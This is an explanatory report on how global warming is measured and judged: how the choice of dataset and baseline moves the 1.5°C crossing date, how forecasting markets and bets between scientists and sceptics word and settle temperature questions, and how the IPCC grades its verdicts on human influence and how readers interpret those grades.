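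The WMO does something similar when it combines datasets. It measures each one from 1981–2010 and adds 0.69°C, the IPCC's 2021 estimate of the earlier warming. This lets it include reanalyses and also NASA's record, which starts in 1880. Forster and colleagues use only four datasets, all of which go back to 1850. The three approaches give different values for the same years:

| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
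|---|---|---|
| Forster and colleagues, four datasets | 1.51°C | 1.39°C |
| WMO, six datasets for 2024 and eight for 2025 | 1.55°C | 1.44°C |
| Copernicus, ERA5 alone | 1.60°C | 1.47°C |

At a warming rate of 0.27°C a decade, the 0.08°C gap for 2025 moves the crossing by about three years. The constant the WMO uses for earlier warming can account for only about 0.01°C of the difference between its estimate and that of Forster and colleagues, because earlier warming is 0.68°C in current datasets. The rest comes from which datasets each estimate includes.

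All three sources put 2024 above 1.5°C, but the four datasets behind the lowest figure ranged from 1.46 to 1.56°C. So whether 2024 was the first year above 1.5°C depends on the choice of dataset.

### Crossing dates from five datasets

Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), set out to test whether warming has sped up, and calculated a crossing year from each of five datasets along the way. (Grant Foster is a retired statistician, not the Piers Forster who leads the *Indicators*.) They first removed the effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, using the model

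*x*(*t*) = *g*(*t*) + *aV* + *bN* + *cS* + noise.

Here *x* is the measured temperature, *g* is a smooth curve for the long-term trend, *V* is the amount of volcanic particles in the air, *N* is an El Niño index and *S* is the number of sunspots. *V*, *N* and *S* were each shifted by the number of months that fit best.

They found the constants by drawing a smooth curve through the data and fitting the remainder to the three natural influences. They then subtracted those influences from the original data, drew a new curve through the result and repeated the procedure. After four repetitions, the numbers were changing by less than 0.01°C.

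Foster and Rahmstorf then tested whether a straight line still fit the adjusted temperatures since 1970 by comparing it with a steadily bending curve and with a line that has a single kink. Both tests rejected the straight line with more than 98% confidence in all five datasets, and the kink fell in 2013 or 2014. On the unadjusted data, neither test reached the customary 95% confidence level.

| Dataset | Present rate per decade, steady curve | Present rate per decade, line with a kink | Year of crossing 1.5°C, line with a kink |
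|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 0.27°C | 0.36°C | 2028 |
| NOAA (US weather and ocean agency) | 0.27°C | 0.36°C | 2028 |
| HadCRUT5 | 0.25°C | 0.34°C | 2029 |
| Berkeley Earth | 0.25°C | 0.36°C | 2028 |
| ERA5 | 0.29°C | 0.42°C | 2026 |

The three-year spread in crossing dates comes from differences among the five datasets over the last few decades, when thermometers were plentiful. The baseline isn't the cause, because Foster and Rahmstorf set all five to the same average, 0.88°C, for 1991–2020. Agreeing on a baseline therefore leaves a good part of the dating problem unsolved.

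### Whether warming has accelerated

Foster and Rahmstorf note that the steady curve and the kinked line cannot both be right, because they give incompatible rates for the last decade. They prefer the kinked line because simple ten-year trends agree with it better. Their tests are good evidence against a constant rate since 1970, but much weaker evidence that the current rate is 0.36°C a decade.

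The main technical objection is that the tests treat the adjusted data as if natural variation had been removed exactly. Lenssen (2026) notes this in *How robust is our accelerometer?* but considers the methods generally sound. Foster and Rahmstorf concede that some of El Niño's warmth may remain in the adjusted data for 2023 and 2024. Without those two years, only the NASA and NOAA datasets still reach 95% confidence.

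Claudie Beaulieu's 2024 study found no detectable acceleration in unadjusted data. In *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* (Tandon, 2026), Beaulieu called the agreement across five independent datasets reassuring but said the acceleration might prove temporary. The agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the datasets draw on many of the same thermometers and Foster and Rahmstorf used the same El Niño index to adjust all of them. If the adjustment left in some of El Niño's warmth, it would appear in all five.

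Other scientists disagree about how much the warming rate has changed. Tandon reports that Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania sees no evidence of acceleration in the past ten years and attributes the recent spikes to El Niño. Zeke Hausfather, one of the *Indicators* team, doubts that the rate has reached 0.35°C a decade and prefers the team's estimate of 0.27°C. Piers Forster prefers the phrase "unprecedented rates of warming", which doesn't imply that the rate will keep rising. Two other papers also find acceleration. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) supports Foster and Rahmstorf's main conclusion with different statistics. *Remarks on the acceleration of global warming and the imminent breach* (2026) finds only a small step about fifteen years ago, when the rate rose from about 0.2 to 0.25°C a decade.

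There is also a plausible physical cause, the clean-up of sulphur pollution that had been cooling the planet. Forster and colleagues identify this as the main reason human-induced warming has sped up since the 2000s. They add that the clean-up has recently slowed, which has slightly reduced the rate of warming over the last three years.

The best independent evidence comes from the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it gives off. Forster and colleagues estimate it mainly from temperatures deep in the ocean. It rose from 0.40 watts per square metre in 1976–1995 to 1.04 in 2006–2025. Because this estimate doesn't depend on correcting surface temperatures for El Niño, it is more persuasive than another curve fitted to those temperatures. It is evidence that warming is faster than in the late twentieth century, but it doesn't show whether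 the present rate is 0.27 or 0.36°C a decade.

The dispute has little effect on the 1.5°C date. Most of Foster and Rahmstorf's datasets give 2028, against about 2030 in the *Indicators*. Foster stressed, in a comment on Lenssen's article, that the 2028 date was not a prediction, only what would happen if the last decade's pace continued. Rahmstorf told AGU, in *In a first, researchers confirm global warming has accelerated in last decade* (2026), that the crossing might come later if the decade proves to be an outlier.

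### Revisions to past temperatures

Estimates of how much warmer 2003–2012 was than 1850–1900 have changed since the IPCC's 2013 report, which put the difference at 0.78°C. The IPCC's 2021 report put it at 0.90°C, and current datasets give 0.89°C. The estimates changed because researchers improved their methods and filled gaps in the record.

The estimate of human-induced warming in 2017 also rose by 0.12°C, partly because the IPCC's 2018 report used only one attribution method and rounded to the nearest tenth of a degree.

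The latest dataset revisions have lowered estimates of warming. In 2025 Berkeley Earth released a new version of its record with higher land temperatures for the nineteenth century. This reduced its estimate of warming up to 2015–2024 from 1.26 to 1.22°C, a difference equal to about a year and a half of warming at the current rate. A new version of HadCRUT5 also slightly reduced the warming reported in the 2026 edition of the *Indicators*. This is partly why human-induced warming appears to have risen by only 0.01°C between 2024 and 2025, from 1.36 to 1.37°C, when the underlying rate would imply almost 0.03°C.

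Averaging several datasets limits the effect of a revision to any one of them. Berkeley Earth's change was the largest to any of the four since 2021, yet according to Forster's supplement it moved the combined figure by only about 0.01°C. However, the supplement gives 2024 as 1.52°C in one passage and 1.51°C in the next. This difference is scientifically unimportant given the uncertainty of ±0.13°C, but it would decide a bet on whether the year exceeded 1.51°C.

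### The threat to the observing systems

Forster and colleagues warn that political and funding decisions threaten future monitoring, and that many of their indicators depend on programmes such as the Global Climate Observing System, which coordinates measurements between countries. The record of the energy imbalance is especially at risk because agencies are retiring the satellites that measure it directly, and the ocean network has gaps and too little money for maintenance. Losing these measurements would remove one of the few checks on the surface temperature record that use different instruments.

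The surface temperature record is in less danger. All four datasets in the *Indicators* still have support. Fewer stations report promptly than eventually contribute to the record, which adds only slightly to the uncertainty of recent years. But although scientists can reanalyse old readings with better methods, as they have done for the nineteenth century, they can't recover readings that nobody took.

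### What a trusted baseline and dataset need

Temperature records are easier to trust when they can be checked against separate instruments and other research groups' work, but counting datasets overstates this protection. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the three records then reaching back to 1850 all used the same estimates of sea temperature, so an error in those estimates would have affected all three. Ocean heat measurements and satellites are a better check than another average of the same stations.

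People can use published uncertainty estimates to judge when a disagreement matters, but many of these estimates are older than the temperatures themselves. HadCRUT5 is the only one of the four datasets whose makers regularly publish a large set of alternative versions, each consistent with the known errors. For the yearly update, Forster and colleagues assume that every dataset's uncertainty is still as wide as it was in the IPCC's 2021 report.

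The baseline also has to be set before people know what result it will give. The IPCC was already counting from 1850–1900 in 2013, when it estimated warming at about half of 1.5°C. In 2017, Hawkins and colleagues suggested that governments could avoid the uncertain nineteenth century by restating the limit relative to 1986–2005. They estimated that the world had warmed by 0.55 to 0.80°C before that period, so the restated limit could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.95°C. That 0.25°C range equals about nine years of warming at today's rate. With the crossing only a few years away, any government that proposed a number now would in effect be choosing whether the world had already broken the limit.

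## How forecasting platforms word and settle warming questions

Platforms that run public forecasts of global temperature have to choose a dataset, a baseline and an averaging period in advance, because points or money depend on the result. Metaculus gives points for accuracy. Manifold uses play money and lets anyone write a question. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, and US federal regulators oversee Kalshi. On these markets, a share pays a fixed sum, such as $1, if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a price of 60 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 60%.

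### Hottest-year markets

The simplest warming question is whether a given year will be the hottest on record. Polymarket's version for 2025 had $3 million in trading, according to Struct's *Will 2025 be the hottest year on record?*, which displays the platform's rules and data.

Kalshi and Polymarket both use NASA's temperature index, which gives each year's departure from the 1951–1980 average to two decimal places. Under Kalshi's *GLBTEMP (AMENDMENT)*, the year's value must be "strictly greater than" the number to beat, so a tie resolves to No. The contract expires at 10 a.m. after NASA publishes the figure, or three months after the year ends if that comes sooner, and later revisions don't count. Traders would depend on Kalshi's judgment if NASA's data became unreliable, because Kalshi can then switch to another source even after trading has begun, according to its *CFTC Regulation 40.6(a)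 Notification* (2023), a filing to its regulator.

A market on whether a year will be the hottest on record can settle wrongly if it uses a fixed threshold, because earlier temperatures can be revised. Struct's *Will 2024 be the hottest year on record?* shows that Polymarket set the threshold for 2024 at 1.18°C, one hundredth of a degree above the 2023 record. If NASA had then revised 2023 up to 1.19°C, a 2024 value of 1.18°C would have settled the market as yes even though 2024 was only the second-hottest year. For 2025, Polymarket dropped the fixed number and compared the new value with every earlier year's. Kalshi had already changed its terms in 2023 to allow a comparison with another year, mainly so that trading could open before anyone knew the current year's temperature.

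Orrery's *Will 2024 be the hottest year on record?* shows Polymarket's 2024 market ending at yes, and Orrery's *Will 2025 be the hottest year on record?* shows the 2025 market ending at no. Neither result seems to have caused a public dispute.

A missing NASA figure might have led markets to settle differently. If NASA had published nothing by 1 March 2025, Polymarket would have settled the hottest-year market by "a consensus of credible reporting". Struct's *Global heat increase less than 1.22°C for 2024* shows a different fallback for a market on the same figure, under which "less than 1.22°C" would have won automatically, however hot the year had been.

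Brown (2026) reported in *Fair Value Weather & Climate* that in August 2026 traders put the chance of a record-warm year at 36% on ForecastEx, 65% on Kalshi and 70% on Polymarket. ForecastEx uses NOAA's data, in which the 2024 record was harder to beat. To break it, the last five months of 2026 would have to average 1.42°C above the twentieth-century level, nearly 0.3°C more than the first seven. That had happened only once since 1850. But Brown's model gave 48% with NOAA's data and 53% with NASA's, so the choice of dataset explains perhaps five points of the roughly thirty-point gap. Brown, who works for an affiliate of ForecastEx, argued that ForecastEx's price was too low.

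### Whether 2024 was above 1.5°C

In late 2024, Carbon Brief's *State of the climate* (2024) projected warming for the year ranging from 1.44°C in NOAA's data to 1.61°C in Berkeley Earth's. Anyone writing a question about that year could therefore largely determine the answer through their choice of dataset.

Manifold's *Will global warming be 1.5 °Celsius or higher in 2024* used Berkeley Earth's annual figure and counted 1.50°C or more as yes. The figure was 1.62°C, so the market settled as yes. Just before the market settled, one trader saw a website showing 1.3°C and asked why everyone else was so sure. Another replied that this was probably a thirty-year average.

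Manifold's *Will the world pass 1.5 C average annual temperature by 2030?* was vaguer and ran into worse trouble. It began with no dataset, no baseline and a closing date years too early. After it closed, a moderator reopened it but could not edit the description, so the new rules went into a comment. Any year from 2023 to 2029 would count if NASA's figure passed 1.50°C. A trader then asked about the baseline, because NASA's index measures warming from the 1951–1980 average, while the 1.5°C limit is measured from pre-industrial temperatures. After 2024 ended, the same trader said the market could settle as yes, citing a chart that showed 1.53°C. But the chart's publisher had switched to another dataset, and NASA's own figure was 1.47°C above pre-industrial temperatures. The trader withdrew the claim. Other traders had discussed annulling the market, but it stayed open.

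The same year can therefore settle a question either way:

| Wording | Figure for 2024 | Above 1.5°C? |
|---|---|---|
| Annual average, Berkeley Earth, from 1850–1900 | 1.62°C | Yes |
| Annual average, WMO, from 1850–1900 | 1.55°C | Yes |
| Annual average, NASA, from pre-industrial times | 1.47°C | No |
| Annual average, NASA, from 1951–1980 | 1.28°C | No |
| Estimated centred 20-year mean, Thorne and colleagues | 1.40°C | Probably not |

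Even a single organisation's work can support both answers. Berkeley Earth's *2024 sets another all time temperature record* announced the hot year but also quoted an estimate that the long-term average would cross 1.5°C in the next five to ten years. News reports are a poor fallback because they can describe the same year differently. WMO's *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* describes 2024 as having "temporarily exceeded" the level, whereas Argus Media's *2024 was hottest year on record* (2025) calls it the first calendar year to breach the Paris limit. A trader could cite the Argus article as credible reporting that the limit had been breached.

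Data revisions can also change the answer after trading starts. The rules of Manifold's *Will global warming be 1.5 °Celsius or higher in 2025* list Berkeley Earth's 2023 figure as 1.54°C, but a trader noticed that Berkeley Earth had since lowered both that figure and the chance it gave of 2025 reaching 1.5°C. The likely cause is the new version of the dataset, which has a warmer nineteenth century and so shows less warming since then. Berkeley Earth eventually put 2025 at 1.44°C.

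A small change in the estimate of earlier warming can move a year past 1.5°C. RealClimate (2025), a blog by climate scientists, calculated that the 0.88°C Copernicus adds for earlier warming would now be 0.92°C if a similar method included DCENT, a newer dataset that shows a colder nineteenth century. That would raise Copernicus's figure for 2025 from 1.47°C to 1.51°C.

### Questions about the long-term level and 2100

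Longer-range questions come closer to what the Paris Agreement is about, and their rules are usually looser.

| Question | Indicator | Baseline | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, year of reaching 1.5°C | 20-year smoothed line on a Wikipedia chart | Pre-industrial | Line first reaches 1.5°C |
| Metaculus, three-year average | NASA's index | 1951–1980 | Average of 1.31°C or more |
| Manifold, more than 2.5°C before 2100 | 20-year mean | 1850–1900 | 2.51°C counts, 2.50°C doesn't |
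| Good Judgment Open, warming by 2091–2100 | Met Office ten-year average | 1881–1890 | Difference between the two decades |

Manifold's *In which year will global warming reach 1.5 degrees Celsius?* states that the line on Wikipedia's chart follows the IPCC definition. The line can't follow that definition in its last ten years, because no centred 20-year mean exists for them yet. The end of the line depends on the smoothing method and may move as new years are added. If a chart drawn in 2031 showed the line reaching 1.5°C in 2029, and one drawn in 2036 showed 2030, traders could reasonably argue for either year. If Wikipedia drops the chart, the rules call for "another neutral source", which someone would have to choose.

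Metaculus' *When will the global annual mean surface air temperature moving average first* uses a three-year average, which lags a steady trend by only a year, but El Niño can easily push the average up. The title gives the threshold as above 1.3°C, while the rules require 1.31°C. Three years at 1.30, 1.30 and 1.31°C would average 1.303°C, which would not meet the rules despite exceeding 1.3°C. NASA's figures through 2025 were still well below both thresholds.

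Under Manifold's *Will the climate heat up more than 2.5°C before 2100?*, a later fall in temperature doesn't cancel a yes. The deadline is less clear, because the rule doesn't specify whether the whole 20-year averaging period or only its midpoint has to come before 2100. A mean centred on 2095, for example, includes years up to 2105. The two readings put the deadline ten years apart, and at today's rate of warming, temperatures would rise 0.27°C in that time.

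Some mistakes are clerical, as in three Manifold markets. *Will the climate heat up more than 4°C before 2100?* has 2050 as the deadline in its rules. *Will the climate heat up more than 2.2°C before 2050?* had the opposite mismatch until its creator corrected it. Traders commenting on *Will global warming be 2 °Celsius or higher in 2026* pointed out that the market had closed a year early, after somebody posted the 2025 figure there and asked for it to be resolved as "no".

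Good Judgment Open's *What will be the difference in the Earth's decadal average global surface* is much more exact, giving the 1881–1890 average to nine decimal places. The Met Office has since updated its dataset, so whoever settles the question in 2101 will have to decide whether to subtract the average stated in the question or the revised one.

### Bets between scientists and sceptics

Climate scientists were betting on warming long before these platforms existed. In 1989 James Hansen of NASA bet Hugh Ellsaesser $100 that a new temperature record would come within three years. It came in 1990, and Ellsaesser paid the following January (Gavin Schmidt, *Don't climate bet against the house*, 2021).

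James Annan, a British climate modeller, wanted bets that would show what sceptics really believed. In Annan (2005), *Betting on climate change*, he estimated the chance that the world would be cooler in twenty years. The IPCC expected about 0.3°C of warming, give or take 0.1°C, and Annan allowed 0.15°C for natural variation. Independent uncertainties combine as

√(0.1² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.18°C.

The probability of no warming would then be about 5%, because zero is about 1.7 standard deviations below the expected value. Annan added another 5% for a badly timed volcanic eruption.

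Richard Lindzen, a sceptical meteorologist, had said that cooling was as likely as warming. But he wanted a bet that would pay him $10,000 if temperatures fell and require him to pay only $200 if they rose, terms that break even at a 2% chance of cooling. Annan took this as a sign that Lindzen privately agreed with the IPCC. This is weak evidence, since anyone may ask for better odds than they need, but someone who believed cooling had a 50% chance should have accepted far less generous terms.

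Two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, did accept a $10,000 bet with Annan in 2005. Mail & Guardian's *Betting on the planet's future* (2005) reported that they expected a less active sun to cool the planet. The two sides agreed to compare the average temperature of 2012–2017 with that of 1998–2003, using a US government dataset. In the year-by-year calculation in *Climate bets* (2018), the early period averaged 0.30°C above the 1971–2000 level and the later one 0.55°C, so Annan won by 0.25°C.

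This wording avoids the whole argument about baselines. Moving the zero point by some amount *c* changes both averages equally, and the difference stays the same:

(later average + *c*) − (earlier average + *c*) = later average − earlier average.

DeSmog's *A 12-Year-Old Bet on Global Warming Is About to Pay Out* (2017) measured from the twentieth-century average before the 2017 figure was available and got 0.54 and 0.78°C, almost the same gap. Averaging six years also reduced the influence of the 1998 El Niño.

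1998 also mattered a great deal in a £100 bet that Annan lost to David Whitehouse, a sceptic. They bet in a BBC radio programme on whether any year up to 2011 would break the 1998 record in the Met Office's dataset, and none did. According to a reader's comment under Schmidt's article, Annan would have won under another temperature record, and the Met Office discontinued the version of the dataset used in the bet in 2014. The underlying warming was the same in both of Annan's bets.

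Comparing averages gave Annan a clear win, but the Russian physicists never paid. He had relied on their reputations, according to Layzej in *climate modeller wins $10,000 wager against Solar physicists*. A comment there, citing a Russian newspaper, says that Bashkirtsev admitted losing but wanted to wait until 2025 to settle because he thought warming was slowing. In a Swedish bet on the rate of warming, each side won one five-year round before one of the bettors died, and the last two rounds never took place. Kalshi and Polymarket avoid nonpayment by collecting the stakes in advance.

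The economists Yoram Bauman and Bryan Caplan clarified the terms of their warming bet before the wording could cause a dispute. The terms Caplan first published on Econlib in 2014 referred to the temperature "increase between 2014 and 2028", which could mean the difference between two single years or a trend. Caplan then agreed to compare the average for 2015–2029 with that for 2000–2014 (Caplan 2014). He wins if the rise is 0.05°C or less.

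Stand-Up Economist's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2026) reports that after eleven of the fifteen years, the later average was 1.01°C, and Bauman needed only 0.68°C. The remaining four years would have to average about −0.25°C for Caplan to win. Stand-Up Economist's *2022 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2022) gave the threshold as 0.67°C. NOAA has presumably revised the older data slightly since then, but a hundredth of a degree makes no difference with a lead this large.

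### Quick proxies and late answers

Forecasters on a hottest-year market learn the result within weeks of the year's end. Few are likely to care much whether one year beats another by 0.01°C, but they get a score while they still remember their reasoning. The long-term level matters more to governments and farmers, but forecasters may be gone by the time anyone can measure it. One trader on Manifold's 2030 market worried that many authors would quit before their questions could be settled. In October 2022, Good Judgment Open stopped taking forecasts on the 2090s. Metaculus' *How much global warming by 2100?* (2017) stays open until January 2101, so nobody who forecast as an adult in 2017 is likely to see the result.

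Long waits also distort market prices. Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will Bryan Caplan win bet that global temperature will not rise* showed a 5% chance for Caplan. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters, who stake no money, gave 0.1%. Someone certain that Caplan would lose could buy "no" at 95 cents and gain about 5%, but only when the bet ended. The problem is much worse for a question that settles in 2101. If money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, it would grow about 37-fold by then. Even a person who knew the answer would have no financial reason to pay more than 3 cents for the winning share, so the price could stay wrong for decades.

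Metaculus has less of this problem because a forecast there ties up no money. Metaculus' *When will be the first year that the 2˚C climate threshold* lists 595 forecasters for warming in 2100, not far below the 693 for the 2026 temperature. Their median for 2100 is 2.99°C, which nobody can score for 74 years.

Platforms usually compromise by settling on a proxy, which traders can easily mistake for the long-term average passing the threshold. ForecastEx sells what it calls Paris Agreement contracts on whether any single month or year will pass a given level. In August 2026, their prices implied a 54% chance of a year above 2°C by 2045. The chance that the long-term average will pass 2°C by then should be lower, because in a warming world a single year usually passes a given level before the average does.

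A five-year average is a better compromise for the 1.5°C limit. The WMO put the chance of exceeding 1.5°C at 91% for at least one year in 2026–2030 and at 75% for the five-year mean. The mean is less sensitive to a single El Niño, and anyone can calculate it in January 2031. A question author could also ask what a named real-time estimate of long-term warming will be in a given year. That comes closer still to the Paris goal, but the estimate's producers may change their method before the question settles.

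### What makes a warming question easy to settle

Warming questions are easiest to settle when they compare recent periods within one dataset, because the answer doesn't depend on how warm the nineteenth century was. Manifold had a hottest-year market for 2024 that required at least two of NASA, NOAA and Berkeley Earth to rank the year first. All three did, although their estimates of warming since the nineteenth century fell on both sides of 1.5°C.

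The expected change should also be large compared with natural variation and likely revisions. According to a 2015 study cited by DeSmog, a bet against warming over any fifteen-year period since 1970 would have lost. Such a bet could easily have won over two or three years.

NASA makes these questions easier to settle by publishing a free table on a regular schedule, for reasons unrelated to betting. Kalshi bars employees of its source agencies from trading, as Solflare's *Will 2026 be the hottest year ever?* shows. The rules still have to specify which column of the table to use, whether the first published value is final, and what happens if no value appears.

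The long-term crossing of 1.5°C lacks most of these advantages. It is measured against nineteenth-century temperatures, and the average will be rising by less than 0.03°C a year when it crosses the threshold, which is about the size of an ordinary dataset revision.

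## The IPCC's graded verdicts on human influence

A temperature record can show whether a year was unusually warm, but no dataset records the cause of the warming. The IPCC has relied on expert judgment to assess the cause, and its verdicts became firmer in each report between 1995 and 2021, rising from a "discernible" human influence to an "unequivocal" one. The claim being graded also changed, so the series can't be read as one statement with a rising probability.

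### Five verdicts and five claims

The IPCC's *The Scientific Basis* recounts that in 1990 the IPCC found the past century's warming to be broadly as large as climate models predicted, but did not attribute any of it to greenhouse gases. In 1995, the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* stated that "the balance of evidence suggests" a discernible human influence, just after warning that scientists had only a limited ability to measure it.

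| Year | Grade | Claim | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | "Balance of evidence suggests" | A discernible human influence on global climate exists | None given |
| 2001 | Likely | The increase in greenhouse gases caused most of the warming | Last 50 years |
| 2007 | Very likely | The human-caused increase in greenhouse gases caused most of the warming | Since the mid-20th century |
| 2013 | Extremely likely | All human influences together caused more than half of the warming | 1951–2010 |
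| 2021 | Unequivocal | Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | None given |

The 2001 verdict was a much stronger claim than the 1995 verdict because it attributed most of the warming to humans. The 2001 and 2007 verdicts are the easiest in the series to compare because their claims are nearly identical. Even so, the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) says in a footnote that its treatment of the remaining uncertainty is based on "current methodologies".

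The IPCC's two earlier verdicts covered greenhouse gases alone. Its *Summary for Policymakers* (2013) covered all human influences together, including aerosols, the fine particles from burning fuel that mostly cool the planet. One statement could be true and the other false, although RealClimate called them analogous. Suppose greenhouse gases had added 0.6°C, aerosols had removed 0.4°C and natural causes had added 0.4°C, for a total warming of 0.6°C. The warming from greenhouse gases would equal the total, but the net human contribution would be only a third of it.

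The 2021 verdict has the highest grade, but its claim is one of the weakest. It doesn't specify how much of the warming humans caused or over what period, and for surface temperature, the 2013 verdict already implied it. *How the AR6 WG1 summary for policymakers compares to its predecessor* (McSweeney, 2021) explains the 2013 grade as 95 to 100% certainty that humans were warming the planet. But the IPCC had given that grade to the stronger claim that humans caused more than half of the warming, and scientists were presumably even surer that humans had caused some of it.

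Government delegates approve these summaries line by line. According to the historian Spencer Weart, Britain's delegate at the 1995 meeting in Madrid suggested the word "discernible" to the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, who proposed it to the exhausted delegates, and they applauded. In 2021, Luxembourg proposed "unequivocal", and Saudi Arabia, China and India opposed it. McSweeney reports that Saudi Arabia accepted the sentence after a small edit.

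### The likelihood and confidence scales

The IPCC gives its probability words fixed numerical meanings. The current ones come from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Extremely likely | At least 95% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
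| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Extremely unlikely | At most 5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

Three of these terms, "extremely likely", "more likely than not" and "extremely unlikely", are optional additions to the standard seven. The 2013 verdict used "extremely likely".

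The confidence scale measures how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they rate agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises from "very low" to "very high" as evidence and agreement improve, but no formula sets the level, and two teams could reasonably assign different levels to the same pair of ratings. Confidence is not a probability, so someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can have very high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%.

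The choice between the scales depends on how much the authors know. If they understand a process poorly or can't measure it, they describe only the evidence and the agreement. If they know the direction of a change or its rough size, they assign a confidence level where they can. If they can give a numerical range or the probability of an event, they use the likelihood scale. If they have a full probability distribution, they publish that. Where the evidence is overwhelming, they may state a finding as fact, without qualifiers. The IPCC did this in 2021, as Ed Hawkins, one of its authors, told reporters.

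The IPCC can also go back from giving a finding a probability to giving it a confidence level. In 2013 it called an abrupt collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation this century "very unlikely". In 2021 it had only "medium confidence" that no such collapse would happen before 2100. McSweeney takes the change to mean that the IPCC no longer had enough evidence for a probability.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay too close to earlier versions. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before discussion starts. This advice is especially useful for a repeated verdict, because every new team knows the last team's grade.

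### Fingerprinting

To show that the climate has changed, researchers have to find a change too large to be normal variation, a step the IPCC calls detection. Attribution is the harder step of establishing the cause, and most of the evidence for it comes from a method called fingerprinting.

Researchers start by running climate models with one cause at a time, because different causes warm or cool the world in different patterns. Greenhouse gases warm the surface and the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere, the layer above, whereas a brighter sun would warm all three. Sulphate aerosols have their strongest effect near industrial regions. A large volcanic eruption cools the surface but warms the stratosphere.

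Scientists use climate models to simulate many centuries with outside influences held constant, to estimate how much the climate varies on its own. Nobody can measure this variation directly because the real climate has always had outside influences.

The last step is a regression, which finds how much of each pattern the observations contain:

*y* = *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *ε*

Here *y* is the observed change across places and years, each *x* is the pattern that models predict for one cause, and *ε* is natural variation. The regression finds the scaling factors *β* that bring the predicted patterns closest to the observations. "Optimal" fingerprinting gives more weight to the parts of each pattern where natural variation is small.

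If the uncertainty range for a factor excludes zero, researchers have detected that cause's effect. If the range also includes one, the models predicted about the right size of effect. Suppose models predict 1.0°C of warming from greenhouse gases and 0.3°C of cooling from aerosols, and the regression gives factors of 0.9 and 0.8. The estimated contributions are then 0.90°C and −0.24°C, a net human warming of 0.66°C.

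For 1951–2010, the IPCC put the contribution of greenhouse gases at 0.5 to 1.3°C and that of other human influences at −0.6 to 0.1°C. It put natural external causes and internal variation at −0.1 to 0.1°C each. The two human ranges are wide because the effects of causes that grew over the same decades are hard to separate by regression. Adding the low end of the first range to the high end of the second gives 0.6°C, and the opposite pairing gives 0.7°C, which matches the observed warming of 0.6 to 0.7°C. The total human contribution was therefore much clearer than its parts, which helps explain why the IPCC could give a higher grade after it changed the claim.

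The result is open to objection because climate models supply both the patterns and the estimate of natural variation. The regression can correct a pattern that is too strong or too weak, but not one with the wrong shape. The IPCC had a good answer on natural variation. In 2007 it recalled its 2001 finding that human influence would probably still be detectable even if the models' estimates of that variation were doubled. It also reported a simpler comparison that supports the result, which is that no simulation with a coupled model of the atmosphere and ocean had yet reproduced the century's temperature changes without human influence.

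### How readers understand the words

People who read "very likely" in an IPCC report usually take it to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* with 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and gave the probability they thought its authors meant, along with the lowest and highest values that would fit.

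One group read the IPCC's likelihood terms without any help, and a second could look at the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw percentages beside each term, either the IPCC's own ranges or narrower ones. A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The table helped only a little. Of the people who had it, 6% gave a range for "very likely" that stayed above 90%, compared with 3% of those who didn't.

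Putting percentages in the sentence reduced the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%. The narrower ranges helped further, raising the share of people's own ranges that fit the IPCC's definitions from 22% with the standard ranges to 39%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. One group had the table and the other had percentages in every sentence. In all 25 samples, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that about 27% of interpretations matched the IPCC's meaning without the percentages and 40% with them. A separate study, *Lost in translation*, found that Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' were.

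Oddly, many people gave an answer outside a range printed in front of them. Some may have given their own opinion of the claim instead of the IPCC's. One of the researchers told reporters that people's opinions affect their reading, although the 2009 experiment found no consistent link with attitudes to climate change. Whatever the reason, anyone who settles a question using an IPCC grade should rely on the published percentages rather than on what the word seems to mean.

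### Criticisms and replies

The likelihood categories overlap. An outcome with a 97% probability is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" at once, so a reader who sees "likely" can't tell whether the authors meant to exclude higher probabilities. In 2001 "likely" meant 66 to 90%, which excluded them. Budescu wants separate categories again, with boundaries closer to ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues derived such boundaries from American answers and tested them on British and Australian ones, about 40% of interpretations matched, compared with 26% for the IPCC's boundaries.

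The overlap is useful because it lets authors say that a probability is at least 66% without claiming that it is below 90%. New boundaries would also make future verdicts harder to compare with old ones. Printing the percentages beside the words avoids that problem.

IPCC authors disagreed about the larger study when Verma, Howgego and Padma asked them about it for the news site SciDev.Net. Shreekant Gupta said the panel would do well to consider it. N. H. Ravindranath saw no reason to change the current terms, since policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to them. This is a weak defence, because people who misread a word in this way don't know they have misread it and so have no reason to object.

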